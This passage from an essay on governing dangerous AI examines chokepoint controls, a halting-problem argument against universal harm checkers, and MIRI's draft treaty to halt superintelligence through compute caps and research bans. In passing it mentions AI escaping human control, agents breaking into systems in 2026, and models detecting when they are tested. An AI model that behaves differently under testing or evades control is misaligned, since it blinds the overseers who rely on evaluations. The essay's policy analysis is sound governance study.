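This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, because no chatbot can supply plutonium. It is fairly strong for biology as long as most laboratories order their DNA from companies that can screen the orders, but it weakens as synthesis machines become cheaper and more common. A capable model might also find a way around the scarce ingredient, such as a compact method of enriching uranium.

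It is weakest where an attacker needs only computers. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so without passing a physical checkpoint. If the danger is that a highly capable AI system escapes human control, the model itself is the hazard, so there may be no later step at which to stop it.

An enforcer could therefore ban only scarce ingredients where these exist, and treat a model's capability only as a reason to examine it, much as the EU does. It would still have to test each new generation of models, because the tests could show that controlling an ingredient no longer worked. Where a danger doesn't depend on an ingredient it can control, the enforcer would have to restrict the models themselves or accept the risk.

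### Can a machine recognise every harmful program?

A machine enforcer might try to do without proxies by analysing each program before anyone ran it. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no machine could do this for all programs. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

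1. Suppose that a checker can take any program and any input, and always say correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and does not if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
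5. Since no procedure can find this out for every program, the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about *every* program. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical, since even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

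A better reply is that an enforcer can admit only the designs it can assess and refuse the rest. It might require each program to come with a mathematical proof, which a simple machine could check, that the program will stay within certain limits. Engineers already verify some safety-critical software this way. The enforcer would refuse some harmless programs because nobody had proved that they stay within the limits, but it would not have to solve the halting problem.

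This reply works by adopting default-deny, but an enforcer that insisted on proof of safety would have to refuse almost every large AI model now in use. A language model performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so anyone can tell that the calculation will finish, but nobody can write down in mathematics everything that counts as harm, or predict what a billion people will do with the answers. If the enforcer accepted test results instead, it could admit useful models, but it would have to decide how much testing was enough, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

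## A proposed treaty against superintelligence: a standing office that classifies research

Since nobody can prove that a large AI model is harmless, a world authority might instead restrict how people build new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of this kind. The drafters work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Their treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades.

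The United States and China would lead a coalition of member countries. The coalition would have no forces of its own, but its members could act against any country that seemed to be building superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. They would normally start with diplomacy and sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the country's data centres. The treaty is the most explicit current design for something like a narrow global enforcer, though two rival states would hold the power instead of one authority. Its drafters acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it and that their numbers are best guesses.

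### Three bands of training

The draft sorts AI training by the amount of computation it uses.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may train without reporting it or asking permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers need approval in advance, may use only listed methods and must accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Nobody may train, except under a carve-out |

The ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train an equivalent model by the same methods. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues kept the main limits in the shorter version they published in July 2026.

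In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The Coalition Technical Body, the staff that administers the treaty, could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

The technical body would also keep a whitelist of approved training methods, whereas most control lists specify what is prohibited. An unlisted method would be unlawful in the middle band even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. This rule would at least be limited to a fairly small number of large projects.

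The draft also requires officials to assume that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits and without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, which avoids arguments about motive. The consultants of 1946 similarly proposed banning private uranium mines whatever the miners intended.

Officials could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else considered safe by the director-general, who heads the technical body. Some of these projects could exceed 10^24 operations if supervised. The director-general would therefore help decide what is safe as well as what is dangerous, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

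### Why the cap would keep falling

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think a cap on compute would fail without it. Better algorithms would weaken the cap, as they weaken the EU's threshold. The drafters use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. To hold capability constant for five years, the cap would have to fall at the same rate:

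10^24 ÷ 3^5 = 10^24 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^21

The new cap would be below 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft, so some training runs that nobody has to report at the start would be illegal five years later.

The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, unmonitored. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to complete 10^24 operations, which makes cheating slow. The same chips could complete 4 × 10^21 operations in three days. To restore the two-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor any hardware with more than about a fifteenth of an H100's capacity. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would cover ordinary home computers.

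The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict research throughout the halt, so that home computers never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the rate of progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the cap would fall to 10^22 in little more than a year. But these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computers to experiment with. A cap on training would probably slow progress, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

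Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years' progress at the average rate. Officials might have very little warning of another jump that size.

### Who can move the line

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's inspections. It names four kinds:

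- training methods that would make general-purpose AI far more capable or far cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the proposed treaty, a Research Controls division would sort all restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it, and nobody could carry out "banned" research. The division would also interpret these categories and could change their definitions as conditions changed. The treaty would therefore give a permanent office the power to classify research, even though a narrow mandate might seem to make that power unnecessary.

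Under Article III, the director-general could immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would create a security risk. A method could become illegal to develop the day after researchers published it. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could reissue the same change after it lapsed.

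The vetoes would stop either country from using the office to ban research in which the other was ahead. But either could also block a proposal to lift a ban. As with the Wassenaar list, a restriction might stay in place after the reason for it was gone because one government found it useful.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the thirty-day emergency power but has a 15-country Council decide by majority vote. With a quorum of ten, as few as six votes could make an emergency change last. Smaller countries would have a say, but neither the United States nor China could be sure of blocking a ban aimed at its own researchers.

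In the MIRI draft, the Council could also amend the treaty, including the purposes of its articles. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. For example, if the United States and China agreed to add encryption software to the restricted research, other members could only object or leave. Leaving would take a year's notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

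The mandate would therefore stay narrow only as long as at least one of the two wanted it to. Their rivalry makes a joint power grab less likely, but they might still share an interest in keeping everyone else behind.

Scientists would have less influence than governments. They could ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change a definition, and each member country would send a representative to the division. But only governments could use the treaty's dispute procedure, and the draft provides no international court where a researcher could appeal.

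### Teaching, publishing and interviews

The treaty would require governments to stop people from conducting, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying tools for it. The drafters cite the American "born secret" rule for nuclear information as a precedent. They do not say whether a lecturer could still teach a method that was already in textbooks when the division banned it.

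The treaty would restrict research even at the scale where anyone may train a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. Someone could therefore train a small model without telling anyone, but commit an offence by using the same amount of computation to test a better training method.

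Article IX would require each country to have an agency that knows which researchers work near the boundary of restricted research, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. A scientist who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or were now working on similar ones. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in some organisations.

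Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 contributors credited on six leading models and allowed for companies that publish no such list. They think only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

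Inspectors might interview only a few thousand of these people, but the prohibitions would apply to all of them. In his 2026 paper, Scher guessed that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. If so, the ban would prevent much of this work without inspectors. Researchers would also have good reason to avoid permitted subjects close to the boundary, since the division could reclassify those subjects.

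Scher described 28 ways to help enforce the ban or check compliance, including whistleblowers, sting operations and software that monitors employees' computers. Organisations doing controlled research might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Officials reading those plans would have to predict where the research would lead, which Scher conceded is inherently difficult.

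The estimates of how many people to watch also assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what users asked their models to do, or let chips run only approved models. Scher also suggested limiting code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data to make the model worse at AI research, though this would probably also make it worse at writing software for hospitals and banks.

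### How narrow could the restriction be?

The drafters hope that the research restriction can be "relatively narrow" and cause negligible collateral damage outside AI, but they accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

The ban on chip research makes this hard to believe. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips, so a ban on improving those processes could also hold back phones, cars and medical scanners. The drafters point out that inspectors can easily tell the two apart, but this is only true of finished chips. Scientists also use AI chips to simulate the weather and molecules. The ban on more efficient designs would make it harder to cut the electricity that existing AI services use. The drafters want that ban partly because a data centre with efficient chips is easier to hide.

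The treaty can therefore cover research that would make cheating easier, even if it would not make any AI more capable. Goertzel's AI Nanny proposal had a similar clause against technologies that threatened the Nanny's work. The MIRI version is narrower because it protects the treaty's inspections rather than a ruler's power. But a method for keeping a company's computations private might also hide a forbidden training run, and the division would have to decide whether that risk was enough to restrict the method.

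The treaty could also restrict other approaches to AI, but only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The drafters mention brain-inspired systems, older AI based on explicit rules, and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells. The provision is sensible because a ban on one method would encourage people to try others. But connectomics is a branch of neuroscience, and restricting it would affect people who study the brain for medical reasons.

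The exemption for specific applications does more to keep the ban narrow. Article VIII encourages research on subjects such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, provided it does not advance general abilities. But applied work can produce general methods. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was mainly about translation. Under the MIRI draft, officials might well have approved the project as a narrow application and only later discovered that its method worked for many other tasks.

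Readers of the draft have suggested more definite tests. Officials could require researchers to name one specific task, or ban any system that worked well when copied into another field. The copying test would have caught the transformer, but only after someone had built it and tried it in another field. One critic worried that a committee under heavy pressure to loosen the rules could draw a poor boundary and pretend it was a good one. Outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise if they could not see the research.

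The definition of prohibited research is still unfinished. Scher's 2026 paper deliberately left it open, although how inspectors could check compliance depends on it. The drafters have described who would decide what to prohibit in much more detail than how they should decide.

Scher (2025) defended banning AI research as "only a little crazy" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, since governments already restrict research in other fields. His examples included biological weapons, which are much easier to define than a better training method. He also cited the 2014 American pause on funding some gain-of-function experiments, but noted that it stopped only government money. He acknowledged that American courts had left it unclear whether bans on research violate the right to free speech.

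### The reply on authoritarian power

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners. Perhaps one to ten people would then have economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A halt would give societies time to prepare institutions that could prevent this. As safeguards, Scher and colleagues suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

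If superintelligence is as close and as powerful as the treaty's proponents believe, they have a good argument for some kind of halt. But the argument does not show that a halt needs this office, or that two governments should be able to redefine the office's powers. The draft's safeguards are also weaker than the argument for them suggests. The technical body would keep the detailed results of its model tests secret unless the director-general thought disclosure might reduce the risk of extinction.

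A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the attack. But the Council acts by consensus, so if the United States or China had carried out the attack, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

The treaty would have no expiry date. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once AI safety researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods work. NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because thousands of permitted experiments had shown no harm. Under the treaty, researchers could test their methods only on models weaker than the ones they feared, so the evidence for lifting the restrictions would always be indirect.

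### A cap without a research ban

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a less restrictive agreement between NATO's members and China. The agreement would rely on a limit on computing power and let AI keep improving through better data and algorithms. The paper focuses on how the agreement would end, since disagreement about that could prevent governments from signing it.

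Officials enforcing such a cap would count chips and operations, and would not have to judge ideas. Scientists could publish and teach as they do now. But the cap would protect less each year. Suppose governments kept it at 10^24 operations. At threefold progress a year, developers would need a little over four years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today, and could then surpass it. At sixtyfold, they would need just over one year.

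Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

A statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Slowing the work that AI systems do in a few large data centres would intrude much less on human scientists than a ban on publishing and teaching, but it would also do less to stop a small group with a new idea and a few chips.

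Whether an enforcer needs to classify research therefore depends partly on how long it wants to hold AI back. If progress continues at threefold a year, a fixed cap might be enough for a pause of two or three years. To halt AI for decades, the enforcer would have to restrict research or eventually monitor home computers.
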